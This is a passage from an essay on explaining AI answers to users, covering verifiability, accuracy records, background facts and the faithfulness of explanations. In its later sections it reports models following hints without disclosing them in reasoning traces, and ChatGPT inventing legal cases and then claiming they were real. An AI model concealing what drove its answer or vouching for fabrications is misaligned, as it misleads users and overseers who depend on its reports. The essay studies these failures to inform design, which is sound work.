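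The five successes also differ from the 21 failures in ways unrelated to verification. In 17 of the failures, but none of the successes, the explanation showed feature importance, meaning how much each part of the input counted towards the AI's answer. Two of the successful explanations were interactive, while the table describes none of the other 24 that way. Many of the failures involved predictions about people's lives, whereas the successes involved questions with definite answers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the pattern.

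Two of the maze experiments are better evidence than the table because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the explanations were to check while keeping the mazes equally difficult. But their main measure was overreliance, and a fall in overreliance does not prove that a person and an AI did better together than either would alone. A more direct test of the theory would use two groups. One would try to confirm answers from each kind of explanation, while researchers recorded their speed and accuracy. The other would make decisions with the same explanations. The researchers could then see whether the first group's results predicted the second's, without having to judge verifiability themselves.

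In the three results in the middle row, the human-AI pairs did better than either member alone, although the explanations did not allow verification. They did so even without explanations. An AI's answer and its confidence can be enough when people and the system make different mistakes. Fok and Weld's theory is about what explanations add, so it does not account for these gains.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more recent experiments on AI advice based on several kinds of input. Adding explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overruled wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on acceptance did not clearly depend on whether the advice was right, so the explanations may have made people more willing to follow advice without helping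 them tell right from wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which explanations had no clear effect on overreliance, although some participants found them useful for spotting errors because they noticed where an explanation disagreed with the evidence. On average, though, people reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1 per cent) than when it was right (55.5 per cent). Some may have set an explanation aside because they saw it didn't fit the evidence, but others may never have compared the two.

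### Two ways in which explanations mislead

Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of a system's reasoning usually fail to expose its mistakes. They call the first "plausible but wrong", meaning that the AI makes a bad decision for a credible reason. In their example, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights a sentence in which the reviewer is wowed by the special effects. That is a sensible reason to call a review positive, but this review ends by calling the film terrible.

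The same kind of highlight works well when an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers Ulm, and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. One sentence is enough because nothing later in the article is likely to contradict it, whereas a reviewer's verdict depends on the whole text. The officer's question falls between these two cases because the sentence on page 23 probably settles the question about leakage in 2025, but a correction elsewhere in the report could change the answer.

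*Verification-focused explanations*, another entry in Microsoft's design advice, applies Fok and Weld's theory to a similar question. In its example, a system answers that the capital of Lebanon is Beirut and quotes Wikipedia as support. The example appears under a guideline about making clear why the system did what it did, which blurs the theory's central distinction between explaining how a system reached an answer and helping the user verify it. The quotation lets the user confirm the answer whether or not the system used Wikipedia to produce it.

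The other failure is "right for the wrong reason", when the explanation is faulty but the answer is correct. A person may then reject a right answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

How often this happens depends on how closely faults in the explanation correlate with faults in the answer. Suppose the assistant gets 90 answers in 100 right, and its explanations contain a visible fault for 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones. The officer will see 26 faulty explanations, 8 with wrong answers and 18 with right ones. If she rejects all 26 answers, she catches 8 of the 10 errors, but more than two thirds of her rejections are mistaken, so it is better to check these answers again than to reject them outright.

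Some faults are serious enough to justify distrust. If an AI trained to detect lung cancer highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to disregard its diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that explanations have sometimes helped people in this way, but they think errors this obvious are rare.

### Questions that nobody can settle yet

For some decisions, no explanation could make verification possible. Whether a person released from prison will commit another crime depends partly on events that haven't happened. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew everything knowable in advance about the case. Fok and Weld note that it limits how useful verification can be.

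The reader can still check parts of such an answer. If the officer asked whether the company would meet its 2030 leakage target, the assistant could show her the target, the current figure and the rate of improvement so far. She could check all three and might find that the prediction rested on a misreading. But this evidence could not confirm the prediction itself, and a designer should not present it as if it could.

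### What the reader needs to know

Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into when one group member with the right answer can convince the others, in particular a 1986 study by Laughlin and Ellis. The study concerned intellective tasks, such as mathematical problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer. Groups working on these tasks needed only one member with the correct answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others. Judgemental tasks, such as matters of taste, have no demonstrably correct answer, so a group can only try to reach a consensus.

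In the same study, Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable, a notion Laughlin and Adamopoulos introduced in 1980. The group must agree on a system of words or mathematics, and it must have enough information to find a solution within that system. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

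These conditions are a useful guide for a designer. The officer and the company have to mean the same thing by "leakage", and she has to have the relevant figures in front of her and know how to calculate a percentage fall. If any of this is missing, a longer account of the assistant's reasoning won't make up for it. The condition about recognising a solution also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that feature-based explanations failed on hard decisions, where people may not have known enough to judge them.

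The comparison with human groups has limits. The four conditions describe how a correct member persuades the rest, but an AI also produces explanations for its wrong answers. De Jong warns that language models' fluency can make incorrect output seem credible. Members of a group can also question each other, while most of the explanations researchers have tested are fixed text. The officer is also solely responsible for her decision, whereas a group shares responsibility.

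### A procedure for the 40-page report

To decide what the officer should see, a designer can first list everything that would make "12 per cent" wrong, ideally by reviewing a sample of the assistant's past mistakes and recording the cause of each. The designer can then work out which of these causes an explanation could rule out, and how long the officer would need to check that explanation. The table shows an example for 100 wrong answers, using invented numbers.

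| What would make the answer wrong | Wrong answers in 100 | What the explanation could show | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread or invented a figure | 55 | The passages on pages 9 and 23 | 2½ minutes |
| It made an arithmetical mistake | 5 | 250 − 220 = 30, and 30 ÷ 250 = 12 per cent | ½ minute |
| The two figures measure different things | 15 | The report's definition of each figure | 1 minute |
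| The figures are three-year averages, not single years | 5 | A sentence of background | A few seconds |
| Another page corrects a figure | 15 | The other passages that mention leakage | 2 minutes |
| The company measured its leakage wrongly | 5 | Nothing in the report | – |

As in the earlier calculation, suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and that using a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes of the officer's time. Wrong answers then waste an average of 10 minutes per answer, so evidence that exposes 10 per cent of them saves her an average of 1 minute per answer. The two passages and the arithmetic expose 60 per cent, so they save 6 minutes and take 3. The definitions save 1½ minutes and take 1. The sentence about averages saves half a minute and takes a few seconds. Together, these items expose 80 per cent of wrong answers in just over 4 minutes.

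The other passages about leakage are harder to justify. Even if they exposed 10 of the 15 answers affected by a correction, they would save the officer only 1 minute on average and take 2 minutes to read. The designer should leave them out of the standard explanation and put them behind a link. If a wrong figure would lose her 1,000 minutes, they would save 10 minutes on average and should appear on the screen. These estimates assume that she notices every error the evidence exposes, so the true benefits will be smaller.

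The explanation should show the evidence itself wherever it can. A tick beside the words "definitions checked" is quicker to read than the two definitions, but it is another claim the officer has to verify. The designer also shouldn't choose items just because the assistant can produce them easily. An interesting account of how the assistant searched the report may fill half the screen without ruling out any of the six causes.

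The last step is to tell the officer what remains unchecked. Below the two passages, the screen could show the line "Not checked: whether another page corrects these figures." The link to the other passages should appear beside this line. If she finds a correction there, that settles the question, but if she doesn't, some doubt remains because the report might discuss leakage in other words, such as "water lost from the network".

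The line should be specific to the answer. De Jong expects people to get used to repeated prompts and respond without thinking, as they do with frequent warnings. People would probably respond this way to a general notice that AI can make mistakes, or to a reminder under every answer that companies sometimes publish wrong figures. The designer could put the point about wrong figures in the assistant's instructions and keep the on-screen line for gaps the officer can act on.

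Even a short, specific list of what remains unchecked could lead an officer to assume that everything else is certain, including parts she has not looked at. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users. The designer should include some reports in which a later page corrects the figure, and measure whether officers open the link before they use the answer.

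## Giving users facts about the system and about the subject

A designer can prepare some evidence before the officer asks her question. Global evidence, such as the assistant's error rate, helps the officer estimate *q*, the chance that an answer is wrong, and so decide whether to check it. Background evidence, such as the fact that leakage figures are three-year averages, can raise *d*, the share of wrong answers she catches when she checks.

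### What a stated accuracy means for one answer

Suppose the screen shows that the assistant gets 85 per cent of questions on company reports right. If the officer's question resembles the ones used to measure that figure, and she knows nothing else about the answer, she should put the chance that it is wrong at 15 per cent. If she then applies the rule for checking, she will reach the same decision every time. With the earlier numbers, a full check is worth doing only when that chance is above about 16 per cent, so she would never do one.

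For the same reason, Fok and Weld point out that relying on past performance alone cannot produce complementary performance. As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. If she accepts a share *p* of the answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest, and solves the other questions herself, her expected accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

This always lies between *a* and *h*. If the assistant is right 85 per cent of the time and the officer 80 per cent, she does best by accepting every answer, which scores 85 per cent. To score higher, she needs a way to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

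Accepting every answer can still be a reasonable policy. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the accepted answer turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time should, when unsure, accept the answer of an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If that answer is wrong, she has overrelied by the outcome-graded standard but not by the strategy-graded one. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, and telling users the AI's accuracy gives them much of what they need to meet it.

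It is less clear that people use the number this way. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a machine's predictions to help judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Stating the machine's accuracy increased their trust in its predictions even when the stated figure was 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. Adding an explanation in terms of frequencies lowered trust in the 50 per cent machine by about 10 per cent. In a later study of deceptive reviews, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Designers therefore can't assume that a low figure will make people more careful.

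People also seem to react only moderately to errors they have seen for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and getting one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Their average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to about $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves for the further diagrams, so they may have bid less because they doubted their own ability. But this would not obviously explain why the bids fell by only $0.06 as errors rose from one to five, when the error rates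 alone implied a fall of $0.20.

### Breaking the record down by condition

A record is more useful when it distinguishes between kinds of question. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers set the exposure themselves when they recognise a snowy scene. The AI's answer can also help a user decide whether to check it. If a system rarely answers yes wrongly but often answers no wrongly, the user can accept every yes and check only the noes.

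Suppose the officer's assistant correctly answers 95 per cent of questions about single facts, but only 70 per cent of questions that require a total across several tables. If 60 of her next 100 questions concern single facts and 40 concern totals, the assistant's overall accuracy is still 85 per cent. The table uses the full check from earlier, which takes 15 minutes, catches 95 per cent of wrong answers and saves 100 minutes for each one caught.

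| Type of question | Answers | Wrong answers | Average minutes gained or lost by a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 60 | 3 | −10.25 |
| Total across tables | 40 | 12 | +13.5 |
| All questions | 100 | 15 | −0.75 |

The officer would check nothing if she knew only the overall figure. With the breakdown, she would check the 40 totals and save 540 minutes. She could also improve on the assistant's accuracy by working out the totals herself. If she gets 80 per cent of them right, as she does with questions in general, the pair scores 57 + 32 = 89, which is better than either alone. Accuracy would not improve if she were no better at totals than the assistant.

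The breakdown matters less when checking is quick. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the 3-minute check aided by quotations saves exactly as much time as it takes, so the officer saves 600 minutes whether she checks all 100 answers or only the 40 totals. A designer who can't make checking quick therefore has the most reason to measure where the assistant fails.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested records of this kind on 225 people. Each person labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some also saw a warning, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", on the ten items of a type that the AI often got wrong. The AI was right on 40 per cent of five of these items,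 20 per cent of the other five, and 95 per cent of the remaining 20 items.

In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the AI's answers and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. There was no clear difference in the satellite task, where people working alone scored about 90 per cent. People with the AI and warnings did better than both the AI alone and people alone only in the bird task. However, adding warnings to the AI's answers did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task. The clearest evidence that the warnings helped comes from two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also saw the warnings did not.

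In the review task, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the items that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI, since people find fake reviews hard to recognise. But a review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Participants apparently did not realise this, or did not trust the warning enough to act on it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that help people decide whether and how to overrule the AI. For the officer, "Often wrong on totals: add up the figures on pages 12 to 14" would be better than an error rate alone.

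The warnings appeared on the relevant items, so participants didn't have to recognise the type themselves. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied the harder case, in which people must recognise it without a warning. They asked 20 people whether they would use a language model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's failures. But results varied greatly by topic, with accuracy rising from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics and falling from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply.

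The experiment had no untaught group, and most people expect to do somewhat better on questions they have seen before. An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, using the same descriptions, found that teaching did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that both results can be true, because someone may know that the model is likely to be wrong without having a better answer. A warning about totals helps the officer only if she has the time and the tables to add them up.

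### Choosing which failures to mention

Cabrera and colleagues advise designers to keep descriptions simple and to describe only failures that are common or have serious consequences. Stringham and colleagues offer two measures for choosing which failures to describe. Coverage is the share of all wrong answers that fall in a group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the officer's example, totals have a coverage of 12/15, or 80 per cent, and an error ratio of 12/28, or about 0.43.

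In their analysis, Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. With that threshold, the officer would receive no warning about totals, although checking them would save her nine hours. They acknowledge that the threshold should depend on the application. Under the rule for checking, the threshold for the full check is an error ratio of about 0.19.

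A designer can find the groups by sorting past mistakes by hand or by asking a language model to describe what they have in common. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods against known failure patterns and scored the matches from 1 to 5. The best method, which was also one of the simplest, gave a language model all the wrong answers at once, and its average scores came close to 4 in some cases. The method that Mozannar and colleagues used in their experiment never scored above 3.25, so some of their descriptions may have been too inaccurate to help.

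### Explaining how the system works in general

*Pattern 11B* in Microsoft's design advice recommends explaining how a system makes decisions in general when users want to understand its reasoning or when regulations require an explanation. It warns against explanations that are vague, inaccurate or overwhelming, and against portraying the system as more capable than it is. But an explanation can avoid all these faults and still be of little use for checking one answer. For example, "The assistant finds relevant passages and then writes a reply" may be true, but the officer would still not know whether 12 per cent was right.

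*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, suggests that people need to be told how a system works while they are learning to use it, and need explanations of particular cases once they are using it. It also proposes that a successful explanation should let people predict what the system will do, including when it will fail. By that standard, a short list of known failures would help the officer more than a diagram of the assistant's components.

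In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared model-wide explanations with feature-based ones. They reanalysed data from two online experiments, in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. Each participant saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence, and one of the two kinds of explanation.

In the 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, the odds that a person decided correctly were 1.46 times as high with feature-based explanations. High confidence multiplied the odds by 2.83. Cau and Spano put the benefit of feature-based explanations at about 6 per cent, but the coefficients of their statistical model imply the following percentages of correct decisions.

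| AI's confidence (AI right) | Model-wide explanation | Feature-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

When the AI is right, deciding correctly means agreeing with it, so the feature-based explanations may have made people more willing to agree in general without helping them recognise right answers. Testing this would require looking at cases where the AI was wrong, but Cau and Spano analysed only 133 decisions from such cases, all with low confidence.

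In these cases, the effect depended on need for cognition, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano report that among low scorers, overreliance was about 28 per cent with model-wide explanations and 11 per cent with feature-based ones. Among high scorers, it was 17 and 24 per cent respectively. These percentages don't match their statistical model, which implies a rate of about 81 per cent, not 28, for low scorers who saw model-wide explanations in the hiring task. The two sets of figures agree only on the direction of the effects, and even the direction is uncertain with so few decisions (*p* = 0.041).

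The comparison is also a weaker test of global evidence than its labels suggest. The "model-wide" explanations in the loan experiment were rules from a method called Anchors, which finds conditions that are sufficient for a prediction in some subset of cases, so each rule described only part of the system's behaviour. Neither explanation included the AI's error rate. The results therefore give designers some reason to avoid general accounts of how a system works, but no reason to leave out how often it is wrong.

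### How a record goes out of date

A record describes one version of a system on one set of questions. Stringham and colleagues compared several language models on the same school mathematics problems. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, five types of problem met their threshold and accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. With GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, only one type did, and it accounted for 11.2 per cent. Someone who relied on the older model's weaknesses to predict the newer one's would have been mostly wrong.

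In the officer's case, suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy on totals from 70 to 90 per cent but lowers its accuracy on single facts from 95 to 80. If she goes by the old record, she keeps doing full checks on totals, and each now takes an average of 5.5 minutes more than it saves. She also skips the checks on single facts, each of which would now save her 4 minutes. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis whenever the model changes and giving users the new descriptions with the new model.

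A record of accuracy can also mislead when only the mix of questions changes. If 80 of the officer's next 100 questions concern totals instead of 40, the assistant's overall accuracy falls from 85 to 75 per cent, although it is no worse at either kind of question. A breakdown by kind of question stays correct, which is another advantage over a single figure. But the breakdown would also become unreliable if the water company started publishing its tables as scanned images, because the assistant might then make mistakes that nobody had measured.

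An accuracy record takes work to produce and keep up to date. If the designer tests 40 totals and the assistant gets 28 right, the measured accuracy is 70 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 84 per cent. With 400 totals and the same measured accuracy, the range narrows to about 65 to 75 per cent. Someone has to work out the right answer to every test question, and do it again with new questions if the reports change. The screen should therefore show the date of the test and the version of the system, and a designer who can't repeat the test after an update should remove the record.

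### Supplying a fact that the reader lacks

Even with an accurate record, the officer still has to do the check, and she may fail because she doesn't know something about the subject. Goyal and colleagues measured how much supplying the missing fact helps, in the experiment that included the question about a non-Swedish actress. They recruited 100 people, of whom 96 finished, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each participant judged ten of the AI's answers, seven correct and three incorrect. Answering each question required facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs.

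The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, all of which saw the paragraph containing the correct answer. One group saw no other paragraph. Another also saw a second paragraph with the background needed to judge the AI's answer. In the mixed condition, each question came with either that background paragraph or an irrelevant one on a related topic, chosen at random. The last group saw the answer and background paragraphs with the important sentences highlighted in both.

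| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 88% | 61% | 73% |
| Relevant background | 88% | 47% | 77% |
| Mixed condition, relevant background | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| Mixed condition, irrelevant background | 74% | 60% | 65% |
| Relevant background with highlights | – | 46% | – |

Relevant background reduced overreliance by 14 percentage points without making people reject more right answers. The drop in overreliance just met the researchers' threshold for significance (*p* = 0.01). The rise in overall accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent was not significant (*p* = 0.14), partly because only three in ten of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants judged the AI's answers but did not give their own, so the experiment did not test complementary performance.

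People accepted almost half of the wrong answers even with everything they needed on the screen. They were also correctly told in the instructions that the AI was right 70 per cent of the time, yet without background they agreed with about 80 per cent of its answers. Every group read the same instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have agreed even more often without them.

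Background also seemed to make people more confident. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence rose from 4.05 to 4.49 for correct judgements and from 3.55 to 3.89 for incorrect ones. Goyal and colleagues call these increases significant, but neither meets the threshold of *p* < 0.01 they set to correct for multiple tests (*p* = 0.08 and 0.03). If the effect is real, someone who reads the background and still accepts a wrong answer may be less likely to check it again.

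Highlighting made no difference to overreliance, and people were about as confident in incorrect judgements with it as without it. Highlighting may save little work when paragraphs are short, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues explained a similar result. People who saw background also reported slightly lower satisfaction with the system than those who saw none (2.91 against 3.13 out of 5). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that designers shouldn't judge background by whether people say they like it.

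Raising the detection rate by 14 points saves the officer 0.14*qL* minutes per answer, or 1.4 minutes at an error rate of 10 per cent and a loss of 100 minutes. Participants took a median of about nine minutes for the whole study, so the extra paragraph probably took them well under a minute to read. If the officer benefits as much as they did, reading a relevant paragraph is worth her time.

### When the background is irrelevant

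One question in the experiment asked which actor first appeared in "The Foretelling", an episode of the television comedy *Blackadder*, and also played Captain Darling. The AI answered Rowan Atkinson, but the correct answer is Tim McInnerny. The relevant background was McInnerny's biography, which says that he played Captain Darling. The irrelevant background was a biography of Atkinson, which lists his roles in *Blackadder* and *Mr. Bean* but doesn't answer the question.

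Irrelevant paragraphs of this kind had little effect on how often people accepted wrong answers, but they lowered acceptance of right answers to 74 per cent, perhaps because people took the lack of confirmation as a reason for doubt. People who saw these paragraphs had an overall accuracy of 65 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw no background. An appendix describes this gap as significant, but it gives the second figure as 78 per cent, so the test is hard to interpret.

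These results allow a rough estimate of how often the background has to be relevant. Compared with no background, a relevant paragraph raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by 14 points, and an irrelevant one raised the share of right answers that they rejected by the same amount. If *r* is the share of paragraphs that are relevant, and *R*, as before, is the cost of rejecting a right answer, background helps on balance when

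*rqL* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*R*.

With a loss of 100 minutes for a wrong answer and 60 for a needless rejection, and leaving out the time spent reading, the system has to choose relevant background at least this often:

| Error rate | Share of background that must be relevant |
|---|---|
| 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 2% | 97% |

The estimate combines invented costs with results from small groups, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. A more accurate assistant has to be better at choosing which background to give users.

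### Choosing background automatically

Goyal and colleagues took the background from a set of questions for which people had already identified the two necessary paragraphs, so no system had to choose it. The AI was a version of BERT, a language model with 336 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which was small even in 2023. It could answer only by picking out a stretch of text. The researchers also selected questions on which its confidence was between 55 and 65 per cent. They caution that their findings may not apply to the longer, open-ended answers that people now get from chatbots.

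No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a current system choose the missing background and measured the effect on people. The closest may be *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which a search tool selected passages from a document to help people check answers drawn from it. The passages made checking faster at similar quality, but they could not supply a fact that the document left out.

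Choosing which background facts to show is likely to be hardest when the answer is wrong. A system that named Alicia Vikander as a non-Swedish actress probably either lacked her nationality or did not treat it as relevant. If the same system also chooses the background, it may describe her career and leave out her nationality. A safer design would split the question into its conditions (the person is an actress, starred in the film and is not Swedish) and look up a fact for each one. Her nationality would then appear even if the system had not used it in answering. Spillner and colleagues propose tracking what the user already knows, but that helps only if the system can also identify which facts bear on the answer.

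Microsoft presents background explanations as a way to follow its guideline "make clear how well the system can do what it can do". That could mislead a designer, because a fact such as Vikander's nationality only helps the user check whether one answer is wrong. It doesn't show how well the system performs in general, so a designer who wants to follow the guideline also needs error rates.

### When to show each kind

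An overall accuracy figure is most useful when the officer is deciding whether to use the assistant for company reports at all. It does not need to appear under every answer. A warning about a particular kind of question should appear next to the answers it applies to, and only where the error rate is high enough to change what she should do. The software should apply the warning automatically, since people often misclassify questions.

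Some questions won't fit the categories. The officer's question requires two figures from different pages and a calculation, so it is neither a single fact nor a total across tables. If the designer has not measured accuracy on comparisons between years, they should say so on the screen, because an officer used to seeing warnings may assume that an answer without one is safe. Cabrera and colleagues found some evidence of this in their review task, where the gains came mainly from people relying on the AI for items without a warning.

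Background is easiest to justify when the same fact applies to many answers. An expert on the water industry can write the sentence about three-year averages once, and the designer can attach it to every answer about leakage, so the system doesn't have to select the fact itself. For an assistant that answers questions on any subject, nobody can write all the background in advance. Given the estimates above, it seems better to leave background out of that assistant's answers unless tests show that the system nearly always picks the right fact. An expert's sentence can also go out of date. If companies started to report leakage for single years, the officer might reject a correct figure because of the outdated note.

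## Showing how the system reached its answer

Introspective evidence describes how the assistant reached its answer of 12 per cent, so unlike global and background evidence, it exists only once there is an answer. It usually takes one of four forms.

| Form | Where it comes from | What the officer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | Software measures how strongly the answer depends on each part of the report | Which pages influenced the answer, but not whether the assistant read them correctly |
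| Confidence score | Software calculates it from the model's word probabilities or from repeated answers, or the model writes a number | How likely the answer is to be wrong, if someone has compared past scores with results |
| Reasoning trace, or a summary of one | The model writes intermediate steps before the answer | Whether the written steps lead to 12 per cent |
| Account given afterwards | The officer asks why, and the model generates a reply | Which reasons could support the answer, but not whether they produced it |

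### Faithfulness and usefulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the process that produced the answer, by changing something and asking again. For example, if the explanation is that the assistant relied on page 23, they can delete that page. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a stricter test in which researchers change the factors that a reasoning trace presents as decisive and check whether the new answer is the one the trace implies.

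A statement can be accurate without being faithful in this sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model learned to say this in training rather than by inspecting its own design.

The officer can still check an unfaithful explanation, such as the arithmetic the assistant might write after copying 12 per cent from a summary. A faithful record of the model's computation can be useless to the officer because it is too long to check. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so checking the record for one token at one operation a second would take over 4,000 years. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* argues for training models to explain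 themselves, but accepts that naming the exact neuron a model used would not help most people.

A short, faithful account of how the system reached its answer can also leave the person checking it unaware of an error. For example, the system may accurately report, "I compared the figures on pages 9 and 23," even though page 31 corrects one of them.

Faithfulness matters to the officer when an explanation includes a claim about the process that she can't otherwise check. Suppose the assistant adds, "I searched the whole report and found no corrections." This should remove much of her remaining doubt, but only if the assistant did the search rather than just generating a reassuring sentence. A designer can avoid this problem by having the search software log the pages it opens and showing her the log.

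### Highlighted passages

Researchers have several ways to measure how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* gives LIME, SHAP and saliency maps as classic examples. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP measures what each part of the input adds when combined with different selections of the other parts. A saliency map shows how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output.

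The choice of method can change which pages the officer sees highlighted. Suppose that pages 2 and 23 both state the 12 per cent fall. The model gives "12 per cent" a probability of 90 per cent if it has at least one of these pages, and 10 per cent if it has neither. Deleting either page alone doesn't change the probability, so a method that deletes one page at a time would highlight neither. SHAP averages each page's effect over both orders in which the pages could be added. The first page added raises the probability by 80 percentage points and the second adds nothing, so each page gets 40 points and SHAP highlights both.

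Highlights on those two pages would show the officer that the answer depended on them, but not that the assistant had read the figures correctly or that no other page corrected the figures. A highlight in the wrong place, such as on a paragraph about a neighbouring company, would give her better reason to doubt the answer, as the mark outside the lung did for the doctor.

### Reasoning traces

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four ways to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when mistakes were inserted, because the model might have used the reasoning and corrected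 the mistakes.

Other experiments put a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in the trace. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. But traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer right.

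If that holds for the officer's assistant, its trace is least reliable as a record of how it reached its answer when the question is easy. The model can copy a percentage printed on page 2 without any reasoning, so the steps it writes may have had no effect on the answer. It probably could not add up figures from ten tables without writing something down, but she has the least time to read those longer traces.

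Faithfulness also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That comparison used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. The paper also cites a finding that internal traces may be more faithful than the text users see. A summary of the trace could therefore omit a faulty step that appears in the full trace.

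A designer should present the trace as an argument unless tests have shown that it is a reliable record. The officer can then judge whether its steps support the answer, especially if the developer has trained the model to write steps that users can check.

### Sarkar's objection to explanations given afterwards

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Advait Sarkar argues that a model asked to explain its answer only generates more text. He reasons that a true account of the process would have to draw on facts such as the model's parameters or its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If the model has no access to these facts when it writes the account, the account cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together does not change this, although it may produce a better-justified answer.

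Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. This reply came from the same system that had invented the cases, so it was not an independent check.

Sarkar still sees a use for such replies, which can prompt people to think critically about an answer. He proposes that the system first say it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

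The objection holds only if a model has no access to facts about its own processing. Several experiments have tested whether models have such access.

### Evidence for limited self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even or odd. They also trained other models to make the same predictions about the first model, using the same facts about its behaviour. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues conclude that each model had some access to itself that other models lacked.

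This advantage did not extend to the kind of question an explanation has to address. Llama scored 74.5 per cent at predicting whether a user's hints or challenges would sway it, while GPT-4o scored 76.5 per cent at predicting the same about Llama. The models also did no better than guessing the most common result when predicting properties of longer texts they would write, such as the sentiment of a film review.

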